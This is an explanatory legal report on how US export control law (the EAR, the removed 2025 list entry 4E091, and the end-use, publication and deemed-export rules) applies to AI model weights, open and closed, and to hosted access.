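# Whether US Export Control Law Can Reach AI Model Weights

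## Model weights and how US export control law works

Export controls are government rules on what people may send, sell or disclose to other countries. US controls applied mainly to weapons until the Second World War, when the government extended them to commercial goods (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers controls on civilian goods, began restricting the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, to keep them from certain foreign military and intelligence services. A trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can send abroad over the internet. Whether current law could stop such a file from reaching a foreign military depends on several separate rules, which people often confuse.

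### What weights are

An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers call the design of those operations the architecture. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, gives the government's account of how an architecture becomes a working model. A model with only an architecture produces meaningless output, so the developer trains it. During training, the model processes large quantities of data, and optimisation algorithms repeatedly evaluate its outputs and adjust numerical parameters inside it until the outputs improve. Those parameters are the model weights, and a large model has billions of them.

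Anyone with the code that defines a trained model's architecture, its weights, and enough computing power can run it. The code is seldom the obstacle, since basic architectures are often public, and BIS judged that reverse engineering one may be much easier than training a new set of weights. Computing power can be bought or rented, and running a model takes far less of it than training one. The weights are harder to get, because a rival without a copy would have to pay for its own training run. A military that obtained a copy would avoid that expense and could train the model further on its own data. The original developer would be unable to log what the military did with the model or cut off its access by closing an account.

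The law treats models differently depending on how developers release them. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, but keep the weights of closed-weight models to themselves. Most people use closed models through a hosted service. They send text to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. The weights never leave those servers, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

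In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. A developer that has published its weights cannot cut off access this way, because other people have copies on their own machines.

Closed weights can still cross a border. BIS noted in its 2025 rule that US developers may need to store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it saw some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries with robust export control systems. The regulations also treat some releases of technology within the United States as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology to an employee who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident,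 the release counts as an export to that employee's home country.

### The statute, the regulations and the licence

Cremean compares three US systems that restrict dealings with foreign parties on security grounds. The State Department controls weapons under the Arms Export Control Act. The Treasury Department runs economic sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which focus on who is party to a transaction. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or similar uses. Commercial AI models would fall mainly under the Commerce Department's system, if they fall under any.

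The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Congress wrote ECRA in general terms and left Commerce to set out the detail in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS writes and amends the EAR and decides on licences. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, Commerce also investigates breaches and enforces the rules. ECRA treats American technological leadership as a national security interest in itself, and it directs BIS to concentrate on core technologies that could pose a serious threat. These aims can conflict, but a control that weakened US developers without much hindering a foreign military would fit poorly with both.

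A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would otherwise forbid. BIS's *Part 736* allows a person to carry out a transaction without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. The government must therefore identify a rule that requires a licence, even if it considers the transaction dangerous. When a licence is required, BIS may grant the application, attach conditions or refuse it, so the requirement is not a ban.

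The rules cover exports, which leave the United States; reexports, which go from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change the end user or end use within a single foreign country. Because people can copy model weights without limit, reexports and in-country transfers matter as much as the original export. A developer might lawfully send weights to a cloud company in one country, and an army might then get its copy from that company.

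All of this assumes that the item is "subject to the EAR", the regulations' term for what they cover. Some things, including most published information, are not subject to the EAR and need no licence under the ordinary item and end-use rules.

### Two ways to need a licence

BIS can require a licence because of what the item is. The Commerce Control List describes sensitive items and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination in a separate table, the Country Chart, to see whether a licence is required. This basic list-based requirement does not depend on the exporter's intentions or the customer's plans.

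BIS can also require a licence because of who will receive the item or how they will use it. These end-use rules, often called catch-all controls, are in part 744 of the EAR. Part 744 also includes the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk. A file that could go to a bank in Paris without a licence might need one to go to a recipient on that list.

A November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, uses both methods. (Following an executive order, the rule writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".) It controls by item and destination when it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand, Brazil and three other countries, though it exempts some shipments to US-headquartered companies. It also requires a licence to send the chips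 anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a large volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. This second requirement depends on the eventual customer and on what the exporter knows, and it can apply even when the chip and the country of delivery are unobjectionable.

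The same rule also formally removed ECCN 4E091, the list entry that BIS had created for certain model weights in 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99, as most ordinary consumer goods are. EAR99 items are still controlled, though people sometimes call them uncontrolled because exporters can send them to most customers in most countries without a licence. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the list and the Country Chart limit the scope of only the first three of the EAR's ten general prohibitions. The other seven restrict activities and cover every item subject to the EAR unless a rule provides otherwise. For example, BIS requires licences for long lists of goods bound for Russia and Belarus,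 and most of those goods are EAR99.

The words "unless a rule provides otherwise" matter because some end-use rules cover only named items. The data-centre rule, for example, covers only advanced chips and related products. So although EAR99 items are generally subject to the end-use rules, whether a particular rule covers an item depends on the text of that rule.

Five of the ten general prohibitions matter for weights:

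- **General Prohibition One, listed items:** no unlicensed export of an item to a country for which its list entry and the Country Chart require a licence.
- **General Prohibition Three, foreign direct products:** no unlicensed dealings in certain foreign-made items that the EAR covers because US technology, software or equipment helped to make them.
- **General Prohibition Five, end uses and end users:** no knowing, unlicensed supply of any item subject to the EAR to a recipient or use that part 744 prohibits.
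- **General Prohibition Seven, activities of US persons:** no unlicensed support by US persons for certain weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence bodies, even with items outside the EAR.
- **General Prohibition Ten (GP10), dealing despite a violation:** no dealing in an item subject to the EAR with knowledge of a violation connected with it.

The military end-use rules are separate from GP10. They are in part 744 and operate through General Prohibition Five. GP10 depends on some other violation and contains no military test.

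Licence exceptions are standing permissions that let an exporter proceed without applying for a licence. They mostly apply to the list-based prohibitions, and Part 740 of the EAR, which contains them, has none for GP10.

### Penalties

The U.S. Code imposes criminal liability only on people who wilfully commit, attempt, conspire to commit or assist a violation. The maximum fine is $1 million, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

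Civil penalties do not generally require wilfulness, so a company can owe one for an honest mistake, although some prohibitions, including Five and Ten, do require knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page puts the maximum at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025, and *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), still showed it in August 2026. Agencies normally raise such sums every year, but a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left no consumer price figure for October 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*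 dates the memo to 17 April and lists export control penalties among those affected.

In large cases, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction. In February testimony, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) described three recent penalties: $1.5 million for Exyte Management, $95 million for Cadence Design Systems, and $252 million for Applied Materials, which had shipped chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List. The Applied Materials penalty was the statutory maximum, which implies that the shipments were worth about $126 million.

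The formula's result is much less clear for weights than for a machine, which has an invoice. A file that an employee copies to a contact abroad may have no price, so BIS would have to argue for another measure of value, such as what a buyer would have paid or what the training run cost. If that argument failed, the maximum penalty would be $374,474 per violation, which is trivial for a leading AI developer.

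BIS can also deny a person's export privileges, a sanction that does not depend on price. A denial bars that person from every transaction subject to the EAR and forbids others to take part in such transactions with them. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing the other side. The order can last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years. A company that depends on foreign customers might well fear a denial more than a fine.

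The fines may rise. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a House bill that would raise the statutory base from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four times the transaction value. Senators Kennedy and Kim proposed the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would also increase civil penalties. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published by the think tank CSIS in September 2026, described legislation to raise fines as still pending and added that government training and outreach for exporters had slowed.

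### The questions to ask, in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* gives exporters a sequence of steps: the scope of the EAR, the general prohibitions, licence exceptions, and then paperwork such as customs clearance. The same order works for weights, with some additions for powers outside that sequence. Scope comes first because almost nothing else in the EAR applies to an item outside it. The main exception is General Prohibition Seven, which can bind US persons even when the item is outside the EAR's scope.

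1. Are these weights subject to the EAR, and does this way of sharing them count as an export, reexport or transfer? Publication and hosted access both raise difficulties here.
2. Does the control list have an entry that covers them? If it does, the destination decides whether a licence is necessary, and an exception may remove the need.
3. Does an end-use rule apply to the recipient or the purpose, in particular one of the rules on military and military-intelligence users?
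4. Can the government prove that the sender had the knowledge which that rule requires?
5. Is there a violation connected with the weights, past, imminent or intended, that would bring in GP10 against people who deal in them?
6. Has BIS sent the developer an "is informed" letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a new public rule?
7. Do the President's sanctions powers reach the transaction, and does the constitutional protection of free speech limit what the government may do about published weights?
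8. If none of these rules applies, what would a new power have to contain?

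## Which weights and which kinds of access the regulations reach

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from a list of exclusions. Weights that a company trains in California are therefore covered by default, and so is a copy in Frankfurt. Separate rules, tied to the control list, can also cover foreign-made weights. A developer that wants its weights to fall outside the EAR must show that they fit an exclusion or are not the kind of thing the EAR cover.

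### Technology, software or neither

The EAR cover physical goods, software and technology, and a file of weights is plainly not a physical good. BIS defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into executable form. Weights fit this definition badly because they are numbers, with no steps for a processor to execute. The program that loads them and carries out the multiplications is ordinary software. Counting the weights as the real instructions would stretch the word "sequence", although they can fairly be said to determine what the machine does far more than the short program around them.

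The category of "technology" fits weights better. BIS defines it as information, in any form, necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. A note to the definition lists "models" alongside blueprints, formulae and tables, so the word probably does not mean AI models there. But if the item is a working AI system, its weights are information necessary to operate it.

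However, technology under the EAR is always for some item, as a blueprint is for a pump, and weights are more like most of the pump than like the blueprint. A developer fighting a penalty would have good reason to argue this, because a note in § 734.3 excludes from the EAR information that does not meet the definition of technology. If weights were neither technology nor software, the ordinary item and end-use rules could not apply to them, whoever received them.

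In January 2025, BIS classified model weights as technology rather than software by numbering their new list entry 4E091, where the E marks technology and a D would have marked software. Lawyers read the entry the same way. King & Spalding described the new licensing requirement as a technology control, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* refers to foreign "technology described by 4E091". Rozenshtein calls weights the technology item itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, treats access to the weights as a probable release of technology.

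Model weights are most likely "technology" under the regulations, but this is not certain. BIS never enforced the 2025 rule, so no court tested that classification. The later removal of 4E091 from the list does not undo the classification, because removing an entry changes whether the list requires a licence for weights, not whether they are "technology".

The label makes little difference when a file is sent abroad, because sending any item abroad is an export. It matters inside the United States, where a deemed export can involve technology or source code (a program as programmers write it) but not object code (the compiled form that a computer executes).

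| If weights are | Sending the file abroad | Giving the file to a foreign employee in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Source code | Export | Deemed export |
| Object code | Export | Not an export |
| None of these | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Weights do not meet BIS's definition of object code because no compiler produced them from source code, though they resemble object code in that people cannot read them. Treating them as object code would also be odd, because a developer could then let a Chinese citizen in its San Francisco office copy an entire model, and no export would occur until the copy left the country.

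### Published weights

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the text current to 13 August 2026, takes unclassified technology and software out of the EAR once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting on a website open to the public is one way to achieve this. Others include placing the material in an open library, distributing it at an open conference and selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. Because the exclusion covers technology and software alike, the developer of an open-weight model does not need to settle which of the two it has.

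Neither the control list nor the end-use rules cover published weights. The end-use rules, like GP10, apply only to items that are subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. This exclusion, in § 734.7, does not depend on who the recipient is or what the developer knows. A company therefore needs no licence to post its model, even if it is certain that a Chinese army laboratory will download it.

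The regulations still cover some conduct involving published weights. Under General Prohibition Seven, an American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign military-intelligence body adapt a downloaded model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

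Some models that people call "open" are not clearly published. If a developer approves applicants one at a time and makes each promise not to share the file, it has restricted further dissemination, and its weights remain subject to the EAR. A licence that lets anyone pass on copies but forbids military use is different, because it restricts how people use the file, not who may have it. A lawyer could argue either way about licences that allow sharing only with people who accept the same terms.

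It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers leaked weights. The exclusion depends on whether the public can get the material, and § 734.7 does not require that the owner be the one to release it. Weights that a thief posts on an open site might therefore count as published. The government would no doubt reply that an unlawful export does not become lawful because it made the weights public. Even if the weights did count as published, the thief would still be liable for any earlier breach.

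A hosted service does not publish the weights behind it. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that § 734.7, which excepts software that has spread widely, gives Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the June order. That argument looks weak for the weights, because subscribers could use the models but never had the file to pass on.

Publishing one model also does not exempt the private models that others build from it. If a US company downloads open weights, trains them further on its own data and keeps the result, it has new weights that nobody has published. BIS's note on modified designs supports this, since it says that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. The January 2025 rule expressly addressed this situation. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), 4E091 did not control a closed model built on published weights if the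 additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. This kept lightly modified models off the list but did not remove them from the EAR.

### Research that will be published

Model weights at a university laboratory may be outside the EAR even before the laboratory publishes them. Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted proprietary or national security restrictions. A graduate student of any nationality can therefore handle model weights that a laboratory doing such research intends to release.

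The exclusion covers weights only while the laboratory intends to publish them, and they become subject to the EAR once it decides to keep them to itself. The exclusion also covers only what research produces, so it does not apply to closed weights that a university receives from a company to study.

It is harder to say whether the fundamental research exclusion covers companies that plan an open release. Their staff do research and expect to publish it, but a company may reserve the right to cancel if safety tests go badly or a hosted product looks more profitable, and it is doubtful whether that counts as intending to publish. Review before release does not necessarily remove the exclusion. A sponsor may check that a publication does not disclose the sponsor's proprietary information, and researchers who volunteer for US government review keep the exclusion if they release the work consistently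 with that review. A developer that lets a federal agency test an open model before release could cite the provision on government review, if its work was fundamental research to begin with.

### Files that stay controlled after posting

BIS has narrowed the exclusion for published material before, most notably for gun files. Paragraph (c) of § 734.7 keeps certain software and technology subject to the EAR even after someone posts it on the internet. The August 2026 text applies to electronic files for producing a firearm, or a firearm frame or receiver, that falls under list entry 0A501, 0A506, 0A507 or 0A509. The files must be ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment that can make the part.

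The paragraph dates from January 2020, when responsibility for many firearms moved from the State Department to BIS. A court injunction kept the 3D-printing files under State's rules until 26 May 2021, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued its mandate and the transfer took full effect (Federal Register, 2021). BIS then applied the paragraph strictly. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), its guidance was that no licence exception was available for these posts, changing the file type made no difference, and files already online before 26 May also needed a licence.

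The gun-file paragraph is a useful precedent for how BIS could control weights. BIS amended its own regulations to keep a posted file under control, and it defined the file by its readiness for use. Weights in a standard format are ready for use in much the same sense, since a person with suitable computers can load and run them. BIS could try to write a similar paragraph for the weights of models above some level of capability. The gun paragraph relies on four existing list entries, but BIS would have to describe these models without one. The new paragraph would also face a free-speech challenge.

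BIS cannot use the firearm-file precedent to restrict open weights today. If anything, the precedent helps developers, because an exception specifically for firearm files implies that other posted files are outside the EAR.

In an older example, BIS treats some encryption software as exported when a person makes it available online to people abroad, unless that person takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. For some products, the precautions include checking whether the requesting computer has a foreign government address and having the recipient acknowledge that the software is not for a government user. A foreign army could get round both checks with an ordinary private account. Publicly available encryption source code falls outside the EAR only if it meets extra conditions. The EAR covers source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. BIS can therefore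 define posting as an export, but it has not done so for weights.

### When the file moves

For unpublished weights, the second question is whether a given movement is an export. Section 734.13 covers sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, so uploading weights to a server in Singapore and carrying them abroad on a drive both count. The recipient's identity does not matter at this stage, so a company that moves weights to its own foreign data centre has exported them.

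Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it, the encryption meets a US government standard or is equally effective, no third party receives the means of decryption, and the developer does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. A company can keep a backup of its weights in Ireland on these terms. Running the model there would ordinarily not meet them, because the processors need the weights in unencrypted form.

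The EAR's definitions can cover the theft of weights. Taking an item out of the country is an export no matter who does it, and § 734.15 requires authorisation for any act that releases technology "to yourself or another person". Hackers who obtain weights from a US server have breached the EAR if a lawful transfer to them would have needed a licence. So has an employee who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to such a release. The company that lost the weights has not "sent" them in any ordinary sense. The rule is much easier to enforce against insiders, who live within reach of US courts, than against a foreign intelligence service.

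For employees inside the United States, the regulations' reach depends on the definition of "release". A foreign person's inspection of an item releases technology only if it reveals the technology to that person. An oral or written exchange of the technology is also a release. BIS's 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, rewrote many of these terms and updated the treatment of electronic storage and cloud computing. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes from the rule that neither seeing an item briefly nor having theoretical or potential access to it is necessarily a release, because either can happen without revealing the underlying technology.

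For a developer's staff, this means that a foreign engineer who has permission to open the weight file but has never done so has only potential access, while one who copies the file has received it. Foreign researchers who work on the weights through internal tools, changing parameters and measuring the effects without ever displaying the numbers, fall between these cases. They have not inspected the file as they would a drawing, but they have used the technology directly, and a cautious company would treat their work as a release.

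If a German data centre lets a Brazilian employee see unencrypted weights, that is also a deemed reexport to Brazil, although BIS exempts some disclosures to regular employees under conditions such as screening.

### When only the answers move

Most foreign users use the model through a hosted service and never receive the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that this is hard to call a release of the model because the user doesn't see the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein agrees that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of US software as a service, and adds that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January for this reason. The vote suggests that BIS did not already have power over such use.

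The government's best-known reply is that access is only a slower way of handing over the technology, because it allows distillation. A foreign laboratory sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If this works well, the laboratory gains much of the original model's capability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models in this way.

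The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the possibility of distillation is only potential access, which BIS does not count as release. It also draws an analogy to object code, which § 734.13 excludes from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it with effort. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it should not make allowing someone to prompt a model a release either.

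The comparison is helpful but limited. BIS expressly excluded object code, and no express exclusion covers AI models. The object code exclusion also applies only within the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export. And if a laboratory has in fact distilled a model, its access was no longer just potential.

A better answer is that distillation does not reveal the weights. It trains a different model, with different weights, to behave somewhat like the first. § 734.15 concerns revealing technology, and a person can imitate what a machine does without learning what is inside it. Distillation is a good reason to write a new rule on bulk querying, but not to treat one ordinary subscriber's questions as the export of a model.

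Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* offers a separate theory, that a model's output can itself be controlled technology because the definition depends on what information is for and not on who or what produced it. A usable design for a controlled radar part would be just as sensitive in a chat window as in a leaked document. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer.

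Some evidence suggests that models can produce such material. The Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist in the ITAR, the State Department's weapons rules, to test public models from four leading US developers. The testers asked direct questions, without tricks to evade safeguards, and every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of weapon. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they presented the work as a proof of concept. Because the test concerned the ITAR, it supports the theory for the EAR only by analogy.

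If a model's answer is controlled, the exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of it. Just Security identifies that person as the developer, which runs the model and decides who may use it. The developer could not always rely on the exclusion for published information. Many answers repeat public sources, but a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and sending that guidance to one user does not publish it.

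The theory is narrower than it first appears, though, because many list entries for technology cover only what is "required" for a controlled product. BIS defines that as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Its example is a product controlled only at 400 MHz or above. If three techniques get a manufacturer to 399 MHz and two more are needed to reach 400, only those two are "required". A chatbot that explains only the first three has not released the listed technology, no matter how much the explanation helps the manufacturer.

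Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers dangerous outputs, such as help with tools for cyberattacks, but he does not think this settles whether the government can cut off a whole model. A blanket ban would need a preventive justification that the developer's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the June order named two models but no outputs, and identified no controlled items that the outputs would help anyone make. Answers that a model has not yet given are also, at most, potential access. The outputs theory could support a case about a particular answer to a particular user, but it does not make the user's subscription an export of the weights.

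Section 734.19, which neither Rozenshtein nor the Harvard Law Review essay discusses, might give the government another argument. Under it, a software key that lets a customer use a piece of software has the same classification as the software and needs the same authorisation. The government could argue that an account login is similar because it lets a customer use a model. But the provision covers keys to software and hardware, so it fits poorly with the view that weights are technology, and its references to licence keys and renewals suggest programs that customers run themselves.

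### Four cases

If a US company posts a model's weights on an open website with no limits on copying, it needs no licence under the item or end-use rules, even if a Chinese army laboratory downloads them the next morning. Anyone may then pass the file on. But if the company emails the file to the laboratory the evening before posting it, the weights are normally still unpublished, so the email is an export of an item subject to the EAR.

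**A private transfer to a Chinese firm.** The company instead sends the weights to a firm in Shenzhen under a confidentiality agreement. This is an export even if the weights are encrypted, because the encryption allowance excludes intentional storage in China. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the control list and the end-use rules. If the company had given the weights to the firm's subsidiary in Delaware, it would not have exported them yet, because a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person. The export would occur when the subsidiary sent the weights to Shenzhen or showed them to a foreign employee.

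If weights are technology, a deemed export occurs when a researcher on a US work visa copies them to her workstation in San Francisco. The destination is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If she had remained solely a Chinese citizen, the destination would be China, but the company would need a licence only if some other rule required one for these weights.

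A user in Shanghai pays for access to a closed model that runs in Virginia. Under the current text of the regulations, the developer is probably not exporting the weights, however many questions the user asks. A particular answer may be an export if it contains technology subject to the EAR, and whether that answer needs a licence depends on its content and on the user. If the developer serves the same user from a data centre in Japan, it exported the weights to Japan when it installed them there, but the user in Shanghai still receives only text.

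## Whether weights are on the control list: the 2025 entry and its removal

The Commerce Control List has no entry for model weights today. It had one, ECCN 4E091, from 13 January 2025 until 19 November 2026. BIS created the entry in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips.

A list entry makes a case much easier to prove, because the government does not have to connect the recipient with an army or show what the developer knew about the recipient. Without an entry, the government must rely mainly on the end-use rules.

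### What the entry covered

The entry's heading was "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Parameters meant any values the model learned during training. BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of capability because research had found that models trained with more computing power generally perform better.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make it significantly easier to threaten US national security.

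Developers commonly estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. In a technical note to the entry, the figure of six comes from a simple layer of a model. When the layer processes one piece of data, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backwards through the layer to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four, which brings the total to six.

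A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which exceeds it.

The formula can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and counting the rest makes the estimate too high. If the 1-trillion-parameter model used only 50 billion per token, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. The estimate can be too low because the formula omits the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows as passages get longer. A developer that applies the formula only to the main training run also misses any later training, such as fine-tuning, which BIS counted. BIS did not count the work of collecting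 and selecting the training data.

If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, largely on the outputs of its own closed model, which had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶. The smaller model's total would be at least 1.56 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. BIS could therefore have controlled a small model that got its abilities from a much larger one.

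### Why BIS left out open weights

Note 1 to the entry excluded published weights. This partly followed from existing law, because § 734.7 already put published technology outside the EAR. BIS could have tried to amend that section, as it had for gun files, but it decided that the benefits of open weights were, for the time being, greater than the risks.

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also named groups a control would hurt, such as independent safety researchers and small companies that had built translation tools on open models. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks, so its reasons would not prevent a different decision about stronger open models.

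For closed models built from open ones, the official entry set the limit on further training at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The lower figures in WilmerHale's note do not match the entry, and BIS's own introduction to the rule has 2 × 10²⁵.)

Under Note 2, the threshold could rise as published models improved. The entry excluded a closed model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would not be on the list. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Note 2 did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the US control by publishing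 a strong enough model.

### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a licence to send covered weights to any country, including close allies. It then created a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), for companies headquartered in the United States or any of 18 other places, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The exception depended on where the ultimate parent company was headquartered as well as where the servers were located.

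| Recipient of covered weights | Position under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| A French company's data centre in France | Exception available |
| A US company's data centre in Brazil | Exception available |
| A Brazilian company's data centre in Brazil or France | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| A US company's data centre in Shanghai | Licence required |
| A Chinese army laboratory | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

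A presumption of denial means BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. One passage in BIS's introduction to the rule applied this presumption to every application involving such weights. The regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, applied it only to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed places. The difference would have mattered to a US company that wanted to keep weights in its own Shanghai data centre. The company would have had to apply because the exception did not cover China, but the regulation set no presumption against its application.

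The exception also carried security conditions. The recipient had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify the facility every year. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the recipient had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of functions. People who had worked for the government, military or an intelligence service of a Country Group D:5 country could not have unescorted access to the data centre. These conditions were meant to stop a foreign army from getting a copy through theft or an insider, which a licence requirement alone cannot do.

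BIS did not require a licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the listed places. A Chinese citizen with such a job at a San Francisco developer could therefore have worked on the weights without needing a licence under this entry.

BIS gave cloud companies a warning instead. If a US cloud company helped the American subsidiary of an Indian firm, for example, train a covered model, giving the subsidiary the finished weights inside the United States was not in itself an export to India. But the subsidiary could easily send the weights to its parent, so BIS added this situation to its list of red flags. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

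### Weights trained abroad

Weights that a foreign company trains in its own country are not of US origin. BIS covered some of them with a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), which extended the EAR to foreign weights in three steps:

1. The weights had to meet the description in 4E091, including the 10²⁶ threshold.
2. A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, had to have produced them.
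3. That plant or component had to be subject to the EAR and on the control list under one of the entries for advanced chips and related equipment.

The wording comes from controls on factories. For weights, the plant was a data centre and its major components were the chips and servers inside it. BIS believed nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. So if a French company trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris on such chips, the model's weights would have been subject to the EAR. Sending them to an unrelated company in Brazil would have required a US licence, even if no American took part.

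Under the rule, a company could not fine-tune the model on uncontrolled chips, or compress it, and then treat the resulting weights as a new item outside the EAR.

BIS would probably have had trouble enforcing any of this. A chip is a physical object with a serial number and a chain of sales, but to control weights, BIS would have had to discover how many operations a foreign company had used to train a model, which chips had performed them and where the company had sent the resulting file. A developer that wanted to keep buying US chips would have had reason to cooperate, but one in China that had smuggled its chips would not.

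### How the entry ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It objected on policy grounds, saying that the rule would burden US companies and damage relations with countries given second-tier status. It did not say that BIS lacked the power to list weights.

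The replacement took much longer than expected. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS submitted a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026. Commerce withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report.

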